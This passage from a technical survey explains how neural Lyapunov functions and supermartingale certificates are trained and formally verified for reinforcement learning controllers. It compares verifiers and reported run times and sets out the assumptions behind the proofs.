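They took the policy's value function as v, since the expected remaining cost should fall as the system approaches the target. (The inequality they print to support this is reversed.) This argument works without discounting, but with a discount factor γ the value function satisfies V(x) = r(x) + γ·V(x′), so it falls only where the immediate cost r(x) exceeds (1 − γ)·V(x). A discounted value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function, but it is safe to use because the grid check ensures that a poor candidate leads to a small certified region rather than a false one.

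### A learner and a verifier

One can also train a neural network V to be a Lyapunov function, instead of taking v from physics or from the policy's costs. Two programs, a learner and a verifier, take turns. The learner adjusts V, and often the policy as well, until V falls at every state in its training set. The verifier then searches the whole region for a *counterexample*, a state where V doesn't fall. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the training set and resumes training. If the verifier proves that there is none, V is a certificate. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

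Some conditions need no search because one can build them into the network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, x* the target, R a matrix of learned weights and ε a small positive number. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at the target. This rules out the constant function V = 0, which had zero loss on any data in the sampled method described earlier. The verifier only has to check the decrease.

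The search for counterexamples doesn't have to be exhaustive in every round. Yang and colleagues start from many random states and follow the gradient towards larger violations, which is fast on graphics processors. They run the full verifier only after training, when this search no longer finds counterexamples. A failed gradient search doesn't prove that none exist, but it makes the computationally demanding proof more likely to succeed at the first attempt.

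### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

Verifiers differ mainly in how they treat the network's formula.

| Method | How it covers the region | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | Tries to solve "V does not fall at x" for x, or proves that no solution exists | Slows down sharply with complicated formulas |
| Mixed-integer programming | Gives every neuron an on/off variable and solves linear problems for the combinations | Needs dynamics made of linear pieces |
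| Bound propagation with branch-and-bound | Bounds the change in V over a whole box and splits the box where the bound is too loose | The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the state dimension |

Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's output. In the system x′ = 0.8x, with x between 0.1 and 1, the distance from 0, V, lies between 0.1 and 1 before the step and between 0.08 and 0.8 after it. From these ranges alone, V could rise by as much as 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, although it actually falls by at least 0.02 for every x in the range.

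Splitting the interval into pieces helps. On a piece from a to b, the bound on the change is 0.8b − a, which is negative if b is less than 1.25a. Eleven pieces are enough to cover the interval if they are shorter near the target and longer further out. Pieces of equal length would all have to be as short as the first, so 37 would be needed.

With tighter bounds, the verifier needs fewer boxes. If it keeps both distances as linear functions of x, it can subtract them before it substitutes the range of x. The change is then 0.8x − x = −0.2x, which is at most −0.02 across the interval, so no split is necessary. For curved functions, the linear bounds are no longer exact and the verifier has to split, but it still needs far fewer boxes than with plain ranges. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a verifier can also split on whether a particular neuron is on or off, then process many of the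 resulting subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

Yang and colleagues use a verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN. They compared it with a mixed-integer method on networks trained with that method's own code. For a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, verification took 129 seconds with α,β-CROWN and 448 with the mixed-integer method. For a model aircraft, which has six, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds.

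This comparison also showed that the earlier verification code for the aircraft had skipped parts of the region. The corrected code failed to verify the aircraft at all, which shows that the reliability of a formal certificate depends on the program that produces it.

### Certifying the right region

A proof that V falls throughout a box does not make every state in the box safe. A run could leave the box while V is still falling, and outside it nothing is known. Earlier methods therefore certified only the largest region of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues require each state x in the box to meet one of two conditions:

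- V(x) is at least ρ, so x is outside the region to be certified.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

If every state in the box passes, a run that starts with V(x) < ρ stays in both the box and the region. The certified region may now touch the sides of the box over a wide area. In their example, a point in the plane moves a tenth of the way to the target at each step, and V is its squared distance from the target. In a square with side length 2, the older method certifies the inscribed circle (area 3.14), while the newer one certifies the whole square (area 4).

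The new condition also makes training easier, because V no longer has to decrease at states from which the controller can't recover. With this condition, Yang and colleagues obtained a certificate in 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a system with six state variables. The gradient search had always found counterexamples for this system under the old condition.

They also certified a quadrotor that doesn't measure its full state. It has a simulated laser scanner with six rays, and a second neural network estimates the rest of the state. The certificate must also cover the estimation errors, which makes eight variables in total, and verification took 8.9 hours.

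### Letting the function rise for a while

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax the decrease itself. Their function V may rise from one step to the next if a weighted average over the next M steps is below its current value:

(1/M) · Σ_i σ_i(x)·V(x_i) < V(x),

where x_i is the state after i steps and the weights σ_i are non-negative and average at least 1. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, for instance, V may go from 1 to 1.5 if it then drops to 0.8, because 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.94. This suits a pendulum that has to swing away from its target to gain momentum.

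Long and colleagues motivate their approach with the system x′ = 2x + u and a discounted quadratic cost. The optimal policy is stable for every discount factor above 1/3, but a standard one-step construction proves this only above 0.81. Using two steps lowers the threshold to 0.62, and more steps bring it close to 1/3. However, an ordinary one-step Lyapunov function exists whenever the policy is stable, because the system then moves by x′ = Fx with |F| < 1, so x² falls at every step. The standard construction just fails to find one at the lower discount factors.

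Long and colleagues add a trained correction to the value function of a policy from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then test the result at random states. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the pole on a cart. This is a statistical test, although they call it certification. At 95% confidence, violations could make up as much as 0.03% of the states they sampled from for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the pole.

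They obtained formal proofs with α,β-CROWN only for controllers trained together with the certificate. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Using three steps doubled the certified region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only about 10% for the other two systems. The proofs also took longer because the verifier has to bound several future states at once. Using several steps also loses a safety property, since a run may leave the certified region for a few steps before it returns. The proof still guarantees that the run stays inside the surrounding box, so any obstacles have to lie outside that box.

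### Checking one linear piece at a time

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of the network more directly. Each ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The boundaries where neurons switch between zero and positive output divide the state space into flat-sided regions, and within each region V is a linear function plus a constant. The lowest value of such a function is always at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner of a region, it is positive at all the infinitely many states inside.

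The decrease condition also becomes simpler to check. Hyperlyve treats continuous time, where V decreases if ∇V(x)·f(x) is negative and f(x) is the system's velocity. The gradient ∇V is constant in each region, so f is the only nonlinear part left for branch-and-bound to handle. The regions are independent, so they can be checked in parallel, and each region that fails gives the learner a counterexample. In one example with eight neurons, ten of the 16 regions failed the first check.

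Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other tools, with a one-hour limit per run. For a pendulum with a neural network controller, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds, two tools based on satisfiability solvers took 318 and 703 seconds, and one based on α,β-CROWN took about 600. On a model of an epidemic that spreads between connected groups, one of the solver-based tools took 3 seconds for four groups and 112 seconds for five, and ran out of time for eight. Hyperlyve verified nine groups in 17 seconds.

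Checking a ReLU Lyapunov function has been proved co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method can prove in reasonable time, in every case, that none exists. Faster tools can make larger problems practical, but they don't remove this worst case.

The number of state variables is only one source of difficulty, as the largest results show.

| Work | System | State variables | Region | Run time |
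|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with laser scanner | 8 | Part of a box around level flight | 8.9 hours |
| Long and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Volume of 113.5 | Longer than with one step |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic in nine groups | 9 | All infection levels from 0 to 1 | 17 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-jointed arm, neural controller | 4 | Angles within 22.5 degrees | 53 minutes |

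The arm, which is the more relevant case for reinforcement learning, took almost 190 times as long as the epidemic model despite having fewer than half as many variables. Its joints affect each other through sines and cosines, and its controller is a neural network with four layers of 64 neurons, whereas the epidemic model has simple equations and no controller.

### Certificates for random dynamics

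These proofs assume that a state and an action determine the next state. If transitions are random, V may not fall at every step, so the certificate has to limit its expected value instead. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one.

Suppose V is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and that

E[ V(x′) ] ≤ V(x)

at every state that is neither unsafe nor in the target set. Stop the run as soon as it reaches the target or an unsafe state. The expected final value of V is then at most V(x0). It is also at least the probability of ending in an unsafe state, since V is at least 1 there and not negative elsewhere. The probability of reaching an unsafe state before the target is therefore at most V(x0).

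Suppose a robot is in a corridor, three metres from its charging dock and seven metres from a staircase. Each second it moves one metre, towards the dock with probability 0.6 and towards the stairs with probability 0.4. Let i be its distance from the dock in metres. The function V = i/10 falls by 0.02 per second on average, so the chance of reaching the stairs is at most 0.3. The function V = (1.5ⁱ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) stays constant on average and gives a tighter bound of 0.042, which is the true probability. Any valid certificate gives a correct bound, but a poor certificate can give one that is several times too high. The steady fall of i/10 also shows that the robot needs at most 0.3/0.02 = 15 seconds on average to reach either the dock or the stairs.

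Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov condition is of the same kind. Constraint costs are never negative, so d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) implies that L doesn't rise on average. If the robot incurs a constraint cost of 1 at the stairs, where the run ends, V is a Lyapunov function in their sense with a limit of V(x0). If a verifier proved their condition for a neural network L over a whole region that the policy can't leave, it would therefore restore the proof of feasibility in a continuous state space. None of the verified systems above has a certificate for a limit on expected total cost.

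Randomness makes verification harder because the verifier has to bound the average value of V over all possible disturbances. It can do this, for instance, by dividing the disturbances into ranges, multiplying the highest value of V in each range by the probability of that range, and adding the results. If the disturbances are unbounded, as with normally distributed noise, a run can leave any bounded region, so the certificate has to count leaving as unsafe.

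*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains such certificates for systems on which noise acts continuously, and the certificates' inequalities hold over the entire region. The method is still limited to five variables, but it found valid certificates for random growth processes with three to five variables, where an earlier method found none. It also trained a controller for a noisy pendulum together with its certificate.

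### What the proofs take for granted

Every formal proof here starts from equations for the dynamics. If the real next state can differ from the predicted one by up to e, V must fall by more than L_V·e in the model for the proof to cover the real system, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. For the system x′ = 0.8x with an error of up to 0.01, the proof holds only at distances above 0.05 from the target. Within that distance, the real system might not get any closer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes disturbances of this kind in the certificate and verifies six systems, but the disturbance must have a known bound.

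Data alone don't provide that bound, so Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the unknown part of the dynamics is a sufficiently smooth function whose norm is below a known number. Walking robots fit this assumption poorly because a foot's speed changes almost instantly when it hits the floor. The Lipschitz constant is then very large, and so is the margin required between grid points.

The certificate also covers only the chosen region and the state variables in the equations. In the quadrotor example, a short formula for the distance to flat ground gives the laser scanner's readings, but a camera would require a formula for the image at every possible position. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work, and Kushwaha and Biron name high-dimensional and partly observable problems as the main obstacle to scaling both Lyapunov and barrier methods. The Fetch robot that learned to drive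 through an office had 68 inputs, while the largest system in the table has nine variables.

A proof also covers only one fixed controller. Perkins and Barto need a single proof because learning never changes their controllers, but a neural network policy needs a new proof after every update. The grid-world agents of Chow and colleagues went through 400 baseline policies. 400 proofs would take less than four hours at the 33 seconds each that Yang and colleagues report for their pendulum, but almost five months at the 8.9 hours needed for the quadrotor with a laser scanner.
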